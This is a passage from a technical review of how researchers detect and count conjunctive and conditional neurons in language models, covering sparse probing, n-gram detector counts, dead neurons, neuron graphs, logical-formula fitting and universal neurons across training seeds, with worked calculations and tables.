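*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) adapts an example from neuroscience that makes the consequences for conjunctive neurons easy to see. In the example, a layer must represent four shapes in four colours, one object at a time, using neurons that are either on or off.

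| Code | Neurons | What one neuron fires for | Neurons needed to detect "red" | Neurons needed to detect "red circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One shape in one colour | 4 | 1 |
| Compositional | 8 | One shape or one colour | 1 | 2 |
| Dense | 4 | A mixture of shape-colour pairs | Often impossible | Up to 4 |

Every neuron in the local code is conjunctive. Olah points out that a linear probe for "red" would still succeed, even though no single neuron represents red. The probe adds up the four neurons for red objects. In the compositional code, no neuron is conjunctive, yet a probe for "red circle" succeeds, as in the earlier case of the red triangle. A probe that uses several neurons can therefore succeed whether all of a layer's neurons are conjunctive or none are.

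Precision and recall can help show whether a neuron is narrower or broader than the researcher's label. Suppose all 16 objects are equally common. In the local code, a probe for "red" that uses only the "red circle" neuron has a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%. In the compositional code, a probe for "red circle" that uses only the "red" neuron has a precision of 25% and a recall of 100%. Both have an F1 of 0.4. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower neuron, such as a conjunctive one, while low precision with high recall suggests a broader or polysemantic one. All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, which fits the long lists of other n-grams that activate them.

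Gurnee and colleagues found examples of both patterns in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. One neuron in layer 8 fires on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles. One in layer 9 fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs or several other kinds. The layer 9 neuron looks conditional, since it responds to a verb unless the verb has a certain grammatical role. They found this exception only by breaking down the neuron's activations by type of verb, and no single probe for "verb" would have revealed it.

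However, measured precision depends on the choice of negative examples. A neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers had an F1 above 0.95 on its probe data, but fewer than half of its activations in the raw text were on titles. Most of the others were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to affect the score much.

### Depth

A model's architecture limits where conjunctive neurons can occur. In Pythia models, the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer work in parallel, so layer 0 neurons receive only the current token, and layer 1 is the first that can detect a pair. In Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, attention comes first within each layer, so layer 0 neurons can also detect pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single neurons in layer 0 of these models separated bigrams from near misses about as well as those in layers 1 to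 5.

Other evidence comes from the weights. Large input weights combined with strongly negative biases were concentrated in the first 25% of Pythia's layers. Theory associates this combination with superposition. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that these early layers use far more superposition than the rest, and that one of their main functions is to merge tokens into more meaningful units.

Researchers call this merging "detokenization". *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 study that found neurons for "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian". In tests on split words in *From Tokens to Words* (2024), the output of at least one feed-forward layer matched the vector for the whole word 70% of the time.

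Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the roles of attention and feed-forward layers. They split words that are normally one token into two, and compared pairs of words that shared one of the pieces, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". They copied the output of one component from one word's run into the other's, and measured how far this moved the final representation towards the first word. In Llama 2 7B, copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap when only the first piece differed, but 1% when only the second piece differed. In the second case, copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention thus brings in information about the earlier token, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the current one.

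The same division of labour appeared within the first 6–30% of layers in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. The depth depended on how the model represents token order, not on its size. Models with rotary position encodings, which Pythia also uses, needed one to five layers, while models with learned absolute positions needed five to ten. This is good evidence that early feed-forward layers combine tokens, but it doesn't show whether individual neurons do. A layer could produce the same results with conjunctive neurons or with dense weights like those in Newgas's networks, where no single neuron computes an AND.

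Busigin and Pinter also scaled the output of the layer 1 feed-forward block up and down and found that the quality of the reconstructed word changed smoothly. They argue that this rules out a discrete lookup of the word. But it doesn't rule out neurons with thresholds, because the scaling happens after each neuron has either fired or not.

Context neurons are deeper in the network. Gurnee and colleagues found them mostly in the middle layers of Pythia. In Llama 3.1, *Language Arithmetics* (2025) finds neurons specific to one language mainly in layers 17 to 28, peaking at layers 27 and 28. Words in the target language also emerge mostly in the final layers. Some of these later neurons may therefore help choose the language of the next word rather than recognise the language of the text, in which case the two studies are partly counting different kinds of neuron.

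### Model size

To see how model size affects the number of neurons a feature needs, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on k neurons, with k decreasing from 256 to 1. They started with many neurons, removed those with the smallest weights, and retrained. For each feature and model, they kept the score from the best layer.

On average, larger models needed fewer neurons to reach a given score, but the pattern varied by feature. As models grew, programming languages and facts about people became easier to detect with a few neurons, while detection of parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some of the simplest spelling features, the smallest models did best with few neurons.

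Gurnee and colleagues propose two opposing explanations. Larger models learn rarer features, so some features get their own neuron only above a certain size. Larger models may also split one general neuron into several specific ones. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

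Splitting matters here because the more specific neurons are often conjunctive or conditional. A neuron for Python constants, for example, fires only on capital letters in Python code. If splitting is common, the share of such neurons should rise with model size. But the evidence for splitting in these experiments is indirect, because Gurnee and colleagues inferred it from changes in probe scores. They leave for future work a direct test of whether the summed activations of several specific neurons in a larger model predict the activation of a general neuron in a smaller one.

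The result for compound words doesn't settle the trend either. If each of the 21 pairs needs about the same number of neurons at every model size, the neurons for these pairs make up a smaller share of a larger model. But a larger model probably also detects many more pairs, and we can't estimate how many from 21 very common ones.

### Models with routed experts

Many recent models use mixture-of-experts layers, which divide their neurons into groups called experts. A small component called the router chooses a few experts for each token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, trained k-sparse probes for 58 concepts on twelve models, some with experts and some without. Single neurons in experts usually detected a concept better than those in ordinary layers, and the advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts at a time. OLMoE, which uses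 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, outperformed an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Part of this advantage may come from the router. Herbst and colleagues started with equal numbers of tokens with and without each concept, but then tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. If 90% of an expert's tokens contain the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept has an F1 of 0.95. They also kept the best expert in the best layer, which gives models with thousands of experts many more chances to produce a high score. The comparison with OLMoE's larger relative makes total parameter count an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't remove either problem.

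Routing also makes it harder to define a conjunctive neuron. Herbst and colleagues describe an OLMoE expert that specialises in closing brackets and environments in LaTeX. If the router sends only LaTeX to an expert, a neuron in that expert that responds to closing brackets is conditional, because across all text it fires only for closing brackets in LaTeX. A probe trained only on the tokens routed to that expert would show that the neuron responds to closing brackets, but not that its firing depends on LaTeX.

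In the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B-A4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the best routed neuron's top example contained the target bigram for 20.1% of the 1,500 bigrams, compared with 0.9% for the model's other neurons. Gemma 4 has 90,112 routed neurons per layer, while Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer in total. The higher rate could come from the larger number of neurons, the extra condition that the router imposes, or both. This result is the best evidence from probing that dedicated detectors for word pairs can be fairly easy to find in a newer model.

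### Why probing gives no share

The 20.1% figure is a share of word pairs, not of neurons. If each of those roughly 300 pairs had a different neuron, those neurons would make up about 0.06% of the routed neurons in the six layers tested. The true number of bigram detectors could be far higher, because the test covers only 1,500 of the millions of pairs in the text and keeps one neuron for each.

The Pythia experiments have the same limitation. The ten collections contain 157 features, and the largest model has 32 layers. Even if every feature had a different best neuron in every layer, the single-neuron probes would identify only 5,024 of the model's 524,288 neurons, or just under 1%, and the results don't describe the rest. Sparse probes also tend to leave out redundant neurons, since a second neuron that carries the same information as the first adds little to the score.

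Searches for language-specific neurons produce counts that depend largely on the researchers' cut-offs. *Language Arithmetics* lists 681 neurons for Chinese, 781 for Hindi and 1,492 for Tibetan in Llama 3.1. The 8-billion-parameter version has 458,752 neurons, so even the Tibetan group would be only 0.3% of them. These neurons are also candidates for context neurons, and a neuron that fires on all Tibetan text needs only one condition.

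## Counting neurons by the text that triggers them

With a probe, researchers choose a feature and look for neurons that detect it. They can cover every neuron by starting from the neurons instead. They run a model on a large body of text, record every token on which each neuron fires, and look for a short list of tokens or phrases that accounts for that neuron's firings. The result is the share of neurons that can be explained this way, rather than a share of features.

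*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) counted neurons by the text that triggers them in the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models are old, but the study is still the closest to a full count of n-gram detectors. OPT neurons use ReLU, so any activation above zero counts as firing.

### The 95% rule

For this count, Voita and colleagues used over 5 million tokens from Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Hacker News, Reddit and code. They say that an n-gram triggers a neuron if the neuron fires on the n-gram's last token. Their rule for finding neurons that detect single tokens has three steps:

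1. Find the smallest number of different tokens that covers at least 95% of the neuron's firings. Keep the neuron if the number is five or less.
2. Of these tokens, keep only the ones that make the neuron fire at least 95% of the times they appear.
3. Check that the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of the firings.

The second step matters most for conjunctions. Suppose the text contains "security" 1,000 times, and 200 of these follow "social".

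| Neuron | Firings on "social security" | Firings on other uses of "security" | Tokens needed to cover the firings | Share of "security" tokens that trigger it | Token detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on "security" | 200 | 800 | 1 | 100% | Yes |
| Fires on "social security" | 200 | 0 | 1 | 20% | No |

Both neurons pass the first step, because "security" covers all their firings, so only the second step separates them. Neurons that fire on very few tokens, but only on some appearances of those tokens, are therefore good candidates for conjunctive or conditional neurons. Voita and colleagues plot the share of neurons that one to five tokens cover, and call it substantial in the largest models. They don't report how many of these neurons fail the second step. Some of these neurons would be uninformative anyway, because a neuron that fired only five times in the sample passes the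 first step whatever it responds to.

### How many token detectors there are

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors. Its configuration file, Hugging Face's *opt-66b / config.json*, lists 64 layers of 36,864 neurons, or 2,359,296 in total, so about 0.23% of the model's neurons are token detectors. Even if all of them are in the first half of the network, where Voita and colleagues concentrated their search, they are only 0.45% of the neurons there.

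These detectors usually respond to variants of one word. One neuron in layer 5 fires on "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space, and one in layer 10 fires on "he", "him" and "himself". Across all layers, they cover over 10,000 tokens, or about a fifth of the model's vocabulary. More than 80% of them push the model's output away from the tokens that trigger them. Voita and colleagues suggest that these neurons help remove the current token from the residual stream as the model predicts the next one.

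Larger models have more token detectors, but they also have more neurons, so a rising count doesn't show that the share is rising. According to the layer sizes in *μ-MoE* (2025), the smallest OPT model has 36,864 neurons, exactly 1/64 of the number in the 66-billion-parameter model. If the smallest model had the same share of token detectors as the 66-billion-parameter model, it would have about 84. Better evidence comes from the first step of the rule, which Voita and colleagues report as a proportion of the neurons that fire at all. In larger models, fewer tokens cover a typical neuron's firings, so neurons seem to become more selective with size.

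The 350-million-parameter model is an exception. It has no dead neurons (neurons that never fire on the test text), and its neurons do not respond to short lists of n-grams. Unlike the other OPT models, it normalises the residual stream after each attention and feed-forward block instead of before. One exception can't prove that this difference is the cause, but it is a reason not to assume that the share of n-gram detectors depends only on model size.

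### From trigrams to conjunctions

Voita and colleagues repeat the count for bigrams and trigrams. For bigrams, they report only how many are needed to cover each neuron's firings. For trigrams, they also apply the full rule for detectors, with the limit raised from 5 tokens to 50 trigrams. Neurons in larger models again respond to fewer n-grams, and the number of trigrams with a detector jumps at 30 billion parameters. They plot the number of trigram detectors but give no totals.

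Each layer mostly detects trigrams that earlier layers did not. This suggests that later neurons don't just inherit the same few conjunctions, but it doesn't show that each neuron computes its own.

A neuron that counts as a trigram detector may not be conjunctive. Suppose a neuron fires every time "weather" appears, and the word appears 52 times, each time after a different pair of tokens. Fifty trigrams then cover 50 of the 52 firings, or 96%, and each of these trigrams triggers the neuron every time it appears. The neuron therefore counts as a trigram detector even though the first two tokens have no effect on whether it fires.

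This problem is probably common. In a sample of 5 million tokens, each of the 50,272 entries in OPT's vocabulary appears about 100 times on average. A few frequent tokens account for much of the text, so most appear less often than that. A neuron that detects a token appearing 52 times or fewer will automatically pass the trigram test. A neuron for a more frequent token can also pass if that token tends to appear in the same contexts.

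A neuron that responds to a broad topic can pass the trigram test if it fires rarely enough. If it fires on 40 trigrams that each appear once in the sample, each trigram has triggered it 100% of the time. The test therefore can't distinguish such a neuron from an n-gram detector when it has fired only a few dozen times. Live neurons fire less often in larger models, so this may explain part of the apparent growth in trigram detectors.

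One could isolate neurons that need a combination of tokens by starting with the trigram detectors and removing every neuron whose firing can be predicted from a single token position. Removing the token detectors would eliminate some of these, but the limit of five tokens is too strict, because 50 trigrams can end in as many as 50 different tokens. The earlier positions also need checking, because a neuron that fires on whatever comes after "social" needs only one condition, although its trigrams end in many different words.

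For bigrams, this subtraction amounts to the four-cell test:

| Text | "Security" detector | Neuron for anything after "social" | Conjunctive neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "airport security" | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| "social studies" | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| "airport studies" | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The test works only if the words also appear apart. If "cetera" appears 60 times and always follows "et", natural text can't show whether a neuron needs both words. The researcher would have to write sentences with the missing combinations.

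Subtraction would still miss many conjunctive neurons. The compound-word neurons in Pythia respond to too many different sequences to fit within a limit of 50 trigrams, and a neuron for "return" in Go code may depend on a token hundreds of positions earlier. A neuron could also depend on a token's position in the text. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only in certain ranges of positions, including ten in the second layer of the smallest model that together cover every position. These neurons depend only on position, but a neuron that fired on a particular word only near the start of a document would be conditional, and a list of trigrams would not show its dependence on position.

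### Dead or very narrow?

To find dead neurons, Voita and colleagues used over 20 million tokens, adding text such as legal documents, medical abstracts and European Parliament proceedings. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired. All the OPT models except the 350-million-parameter one had dead neurons, and larger models had more. Almost all the dead neurons were in the first half of the network.

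Voita and colleagues point out that a silent neuron could be unable to fire on any text, or could respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. We can calculate how rare it would have to be. If a neuron fires on a fraction p of tokens, and each token is an independent trial, the probability that it stays silent for N tokens is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

This probability is 5% when pN is about 3. For N = 20 million, p is about 1.5 firings per ten million tokens. If a neuron never fired in the sample, we can be 95% confident that it fires less often than this.

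OPT's training data contained 180 billion tokens, so a neuron at the limit would still fire about 27,000 times on that much text. Training could easily have shaped it to detect something useful.

Conjunctive neurons are especially likely to look dead. The next table shows what would happen if a neuron needed two independent, equally common features:

| Share of tokens with each feature | Share with both | Expected firings in 20 million tokens | Probability of no firings |
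|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 20 | Almost 0% |
| 0.03% | 0.000009% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.000001% | 0.2 | 82% |

Real features are often correlated, so useful combinations are more common than this. But firings tend to cluster in a few documents, so 20 million tokens contain far fewer than 20 million independent trials. If a neuron fires ten times in each relevant document, the 95% limit rises to about 15 firings per ten million tokens.

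Dead neurons could change a count substantially. In a layer where 70% of neurons are dead, nearly 26,000 are unclassified, while layers in the first half of the network have at most 167 token detectors on average. If even 1% of those dead neurons were rare conjunctive neurons, they would outnumber the token detectors in an average layer.

Dead neurons can also be a by-product of training. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) found in *Aurora* that Muon, a newer method for updating a network's weights, can give some neurons persistently small updates, which leaves them contributing almost nothing to the output. In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters trained with Muon, about 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons were dead by their definition, mostly in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer were dead.

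Unlike Voita and colleagues, Dewulf and colleagues call a neuron "dead" only if its activations are low compared with the rest of its layer and it receives a very small share of the training updates. In Rnj-1, more than 99% of the dead neurons were the same on four datasets of web text, code and mathematics, so few of them are likely to detect something common in only one of these kinds of text. But a detector for a phrase that is rare everywhere would also appear dead on all four datasets. Their own training runs provide stronger evidence. When they changed Muon to give neurons more equal updates, the dead neurons disappeared. A rare phrase is equally rare whichever method updates the weights, so most of the dead neurons in those runs were probably not narrow detectors.

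This explanation doesn't directly apply to OPT, which predates Muon. Voita and colleagues also found that live neurons fire least often in the layers with the most dead neurons. We would expect this if some of the dead neurons were at the low end of a range of firing rates, but a training problem that weakened many neurons to different degrees could produce the same pattern.

Other models have very different numbers of dead neurons. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, measured the first, middle and last layers of several models:

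| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The near-zero figures in the last three rows are weak evidence of how narrow the neurons are. For models without ReLU, Singh and Sajjad call a neuron dead if its activation always stays between −0.1 and 0.1. But SiLU turns an input of −1 into −0.27, so a neuron can count as alive without ever producing a positive output. They also measure only the output of the activation function, which a gated neuron multiplies by a second value. A fair comparison with OPT would need a threshold based on each neuron's effect on the residual stream.

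### Graphs of triggering tokens

An n-gram count treats all the tokens in a sequence alike, even if the neuron ignores some of them. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for finding which earlier tokens a neuron needs, and applied it to every neuron in a six-layer transformer with 3,072 neurons per layer. The model uses SoLU, an activation function that discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once, so its neurons may be easier to interpret than those of ordinary models.

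For each neuron, the method starts with ten of the text passages that activate it most strongly, and does the following:

1. Find the token with the highest activation, then keep only as much of the preceding text as the neuron needs to reach half of that activation.
2. Replace each remaining token in turn with a padding token. A large drop in activation means that the token matters.
3. Use another language model to suggest substitutes for the important context tokens, and keep the versions that still produce more than half of the activation.
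4. Combine the results into a graph that links each triggering token to the context it needs.

One neuron in layer 1 fires on "except" after any of several words, such as "everyone", and its graph is readable as a conjunction of these two conditions. Another neuron's graph has three separate parts, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English phrase "a fun, over the top". This neuron is both polysemantic and conjunctive, like the compound-word neurons in Pythia.

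Foote and colleagues tested the graphs on ten other passages that strongly activate the same neuron. They compared the graphs with a list of triggering tokens that ignores context, and with a list that requires the same five preceding tokens. They counted a neuron as firing if it reached half of its maximum activation.

| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Token list: precision | Token list: recall | Phrase list: precision | Phrase list: recall |
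|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The most useful figure for conditional neurons is the token list's precision, which is how often a neuron fires strongly when a token on its list appears. It averages 45% in layer 0 and 20% in layer 5. It would be close to 100% if every neuron simply detected certain tokens, so context matters for many neurons in this model, and more so in later layers. In a separate test that supports this, Foote and colleagues gradually removed earlier text and found that neurons in later layers needed more of it to stay active.

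This evidence has two weaknesses. The threshold of half the maximum makes some soft responses look conditional. The method also replaces only context tokens, so the graphs can show that context matters but not that the triggering token does.

Counting the graphs that contain at least one important context token would give a rough upper estimate of the share of conjunctive neurons, but Foote and colleagues don't report that count. They do report 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical graphs. These pairs involve at most 120 of the 18,432 neurons, so exact duplicates would add little to the count. Near-duplicates could add more, because the method matches exact tokens and would miss pairs that respond to the same idea in different words.

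### Fitting logical formulas

Another approach is to search directly for a formula such as "A AND B" that predicts when a neuron fires. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this with AND, OR and NOT. They studied one network that classified images and another that predicted whether one sentence follows from another, but neither was a transformer.

They scored each formula by intersection over union (IoU):

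IoU = inputs where the neuron fires and the formula is true / inputs where at least one of these holds

A perfect formula scores 1. Testing every possible formula would take too long, so the search starts with single concepts, keeps the ten best formulas, adds a concept to each, and repeats. In the image network, allowing formulas with up to ten concepts raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which still left most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

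Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons from this network by hand. They judged 40 to be polysemantic and 88 to have learned a meaningful combination of concepts. Only 10 of the 88, or 8% of all the neurons inspected, had the form "A AND NOT B", such as a neuron for water or rivers that are not blue. Most of the others were better described by an OR of several concepts, and these concepts were often examples of something more general. For instance, "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" described a neuron that detects vertical rails.

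Some formulas in the sentence network were clearer conjunctions. For example, part of one neuron's formula requires "man" to appear in the first sentence but not the second. However, Mu and Andreas included only neurons that fired on at least 5% of the sentence pairs, which would exclude most neurons that need two uncommon words.

A formula that contains an AND doesn't always describe a conjunctive neuron. Suppose a neuron that detects water fires on 900 of 1,000 inputs with water and on nothing else, so the formula "water" scores 0.900. If the neuron fires on only 5 of the 20 inputs that contain both water and boats, the formula "water AND NOT boat" scores 895/985, or 0.909. The longer formula scores higher, although the difference may have nothing to do with boats. A reliable count would need to test each extra condition on new data and require it to improve the score by more than a small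 margin.

The search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) addresses this by calculating limits on how well a formula could match a neuron, which lets the search rule out worse options with certainty. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model instead of people to label the concepts in images. Both improvements would be useful for language models, but researchers would first need suitable labels for text, because the original method depends on labelled regions of images. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the original method applies mainly to neurons in convolutional image networks.

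*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a structured notation for describing features in language models. It can express patterns such as "a politician's last name after a title" or "a colour word in a political context". A language model writes each description after seeing ten passages that strongly activate the feature. Across 1,000 features per layer in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, features in later layers needed longer descriptions with more combinations.

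These features came from sparse autoencoders, which are trained dictionaries of directions in the residual stream, so the result doesn't directly apply to neurons. The growing number of combinations includes both sequences, which correspond to AND, and alternatives, which correspond to OR, and Boggust and colleagues don't report a share for AND alone. The notation could be used on neurons, but the descriptions would need to be more stable to count conditions from them. Descriptions of the same feature based on different samples of its activating text matched exactly only 33.6% of the time.

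## Comparing neurons across separately trained models

Researchers can also look for meaningful neurons without choosing features or phrases in advance. They train the same network several times from different random starting weights, then look for neurons that fire on the same text in every copy, which they call universal neurons. This is a good way to find neurons worth interpreting, because a neuron that recurs is more likely to detect something real in the language than to be an accident of one training run. The method is much less useful for finding conjunctive neurons, which seem less likely to recur and are harder to recognise when they do.

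### Five copies of the same model

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. Within each size, the copies had the same architecture and training data but different random seeds. Changing only the seed is about the smallest change possible, so the results give a rough upper limit on how many neurons would recur after larger changes. The paper repeated the experiment on Pythia-160M.

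They ran the models on 100 million tokens and computed the Pearson correlation between each neuron in one copy, a, and each neuron in the other four. The correlation is 1 when two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. For GPT-2 medium, each pair of copies had about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons to compare. For each neuron in copy a, they kept the best match in each of the other copies.

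With so many candidates, the best match could be fairly good even if individual neurons meant nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore replaced the neurons in each layer of the other copies with random mixtures of those neurons, and again found the best match. The difference is the excess correlation:

excess correlation = average over copies b to e of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture)

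Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.80 passes if the random mixtures average 0.25, but not if they average 0.35. They say there is no principled threshold.

| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | About 464 | 1.26% |
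| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | About 1,534 | 4.16% |

The paper gives 1.23% for GPT-2 medium, but 1,253 out of 98,304 is 1.27%. The counts in the other two rows are calculated from the published percentages and layer sizes.

A neuron with a good match in one copy usually had one in every copy, typically at a similar depth. Universal neurons tended to have strongly negative biases compared with other neurons in the same layer. They were inactive most of the time and occasionally very active. A conjunctive neuron would fit this profile, but so would a detector for a single uncommon word.

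### Labelling a neuron with one feature at a time

To find out what the universal neurons respond to, Gurnee and colleagues inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test takes one label, such as "this token contains a digit" or "this word is a plural", and measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the label explains:

variance reduction = 1 − [(1 − β) × variance without the label + β × variance with the label] / total variance

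Here β is the share of tokens that have the label. The score is 1 if the neuron's activation has one value on every token with the label and a different value on every other token. It is 0 if the label makes no difference.

This works well for neurons with one condition. Suppose a million tokens of text contain "security" 1,000 times and "social" 400 times, including 200 occurrences of "social security". Two neurons each output 1 when they fire and 0 otherwise:

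| Label | Score for a "security" neuron | Score for a "social security" neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Current token is "security" | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Previous token is "social" | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.20 | 1.00 |

With only the first two labels, a researcher would probably describe the conjunctive neuron as a noisy detector for "previous token is 'social'". The third label is enough to identify it. Researchers could also test pairs of labels, since 300 labels form only 44,850 pairs, but the published tests mostly use single labels.

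### The families of universal neurons

Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into families. The last column of this table shows how the definitions of conjunctive and conditional neurons apply to each family.

| Family | What the neurons fire on | Where they are | Number of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or piece of a word | Mostly the first two layers | One, sometimes with a mild second condition |
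| Alphabet | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that start with it | A subclass of unigram neurons | One |
| Previous-token | Whatever follows a certain kind of token, such as one with a comma | Most often layers 4–6 | One |
| Position | Certain positions in the text | Layers 0–2 | One |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout the network | Undecided |
| Semantic | A topic or concept, such as places in Canada | No depth given | Possibly two |
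| Context | One kind of text, such as medical abstracts | No depth given | One, if they fire on most of its tokens |

Unigram neurons are the most common family, but Gurnee and colleagues don't report how many neurons each family contains. Many unigram neurons have near-duplicates that respond differently to the same letters depending on where they occur in a word. For example, "an" can be a whole word, the start of "anagram" or the middle of "gigantism". A neuron that responds to only some of these cases is conditional in a mild sense.

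Some of this apparent dependence on context may come from the tokenizer. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "an" with and without a space before it, so a neuron could distinguish the word "an" from the "an" in "gigantism" using the current token alone. Later tokens can't affect the neuron's response, so it can't depend on whether "agram" comes next. The clearest evidence of conditional firing would be a neuron that responds differently to the same token when the text before it changes.

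Previous-token neurons need only one condition, but a later neuron could use one as half of a conjunction, for example by combining "the previous token was 'social'" with the current token "security". The depth of previous-token neurons roughly fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that models with learned absolute positions, which GPT-2 uses, take five to ten layers to combine the pieces of a word. This doesn't show that later neurons use previous-token neurons in this way, since attention can also bring in the earlier token directly.

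The syntax and semantic families are harder to classify. A neuron for plurals may respond to any plural word, or only to plural nouns. A neuron that fires most strongly on places in Canada may fire only on Canadian place names, or it may respond to anything Canadian. One could distinguish these by checking whether Canadian politicians and foreign cities also activate it. Examples of its strongest activations aren't enough. Semantic neurons are also the hardest to label automatically, and Gurnee and colleagues say their tests left many interpretable ones uncategorised.

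### Neurons defined by their output

In later layers, a neuron's effect on the model's prediction is often clearer than what makes the neuron fire. At the end of a transformer, each token in the vocabulary has its own output direction. Comparing a neuron's output vector with these directions shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely.

Prediction neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens. One in GPT-2 medium does this for whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Suppression neurons lower the probability of a coherent set, such as tokens containing an opening parenthesis. After about the midpoint of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons become increasingly common, until suppression neurons abruptly become the more common type near the end. The pattern was similar in all five copies, and in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.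 Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 medium are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. Partition neurons raise the probability of one part of the vocabulary relative to the rest, such as tokens that begin with a space.

These labels don't specify when the neurons fire. Neurons that suppress year tokens fire much more often when the next token is in fact a year. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. That plausibility could depend on several clues at once, such as the word "in" and a passage about history, which would make the neurons conjunctive. But an earlier layer may already have combined these clues, in which case the suppression neurons would only respond to the result.

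Identifying an entropy neuron tells us even less about when it fires. One in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has unusually large weights but hardly favours any token over another. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at high values, the final normalisation step shrank the differences between tokens' scores, making the model less certain of its prediction. Another neuron with a nearly opposite output vector made the model more certain. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes related token frequency neurons, which move the prediction towards or away from the tokens' overall frequencies. Any of these neurons could have simple or complicated firing conditions.

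### Why conjunctive neurons could be missed twice

In the published version of their paper, Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons to expect universal neurons, which recur across models, to be monosemantic. The first is that important features tend to get their own neuron, and the same features should be important in models trained on the same data. The second is that two models are very unlikely to assign the same set of unrelated features to one neuron.

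A simple calculation shows how strong the second effect is. Suppose there are 1,000 phrases, and every neuron in a model the size of GPT-2 small responds to a random set of them. If each neuron responds to one phrase, a neuron in one copy almost certainly has an exact counterpart in another. The chance falls to about 7% if each responds to two phrases, and to about 0.02% if each responds to three. Two neurons that share one of their three phrases have a correlation of only about 0.33 if the phrases are equally common.

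The compound-word neurons found by sparse probing in Pythia's early layers respond to far more than three phrases. They would very probably not qualify as universal, even though each of their triggers may be a conjunction. If most conjunctive neurons in early layers are like this, comparing models trained from different seeds will exclude nearly all of them.

A neuron for a single conjunction has a better chance. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, propose a model in which features compete for neurons in order of importance. The most important features get nearly clean neurons. Less important ones get neurons with more interference, and those below a cutoff rank r₀ get no neuron of their own. Importance is proportional to r^(−β) for the feature at rank r, with β greater than 1. Under their assumptions, the correlation between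 a feature's best neurons in two equally large models simplifies to

correlation = 1 − (r / r₀)^β

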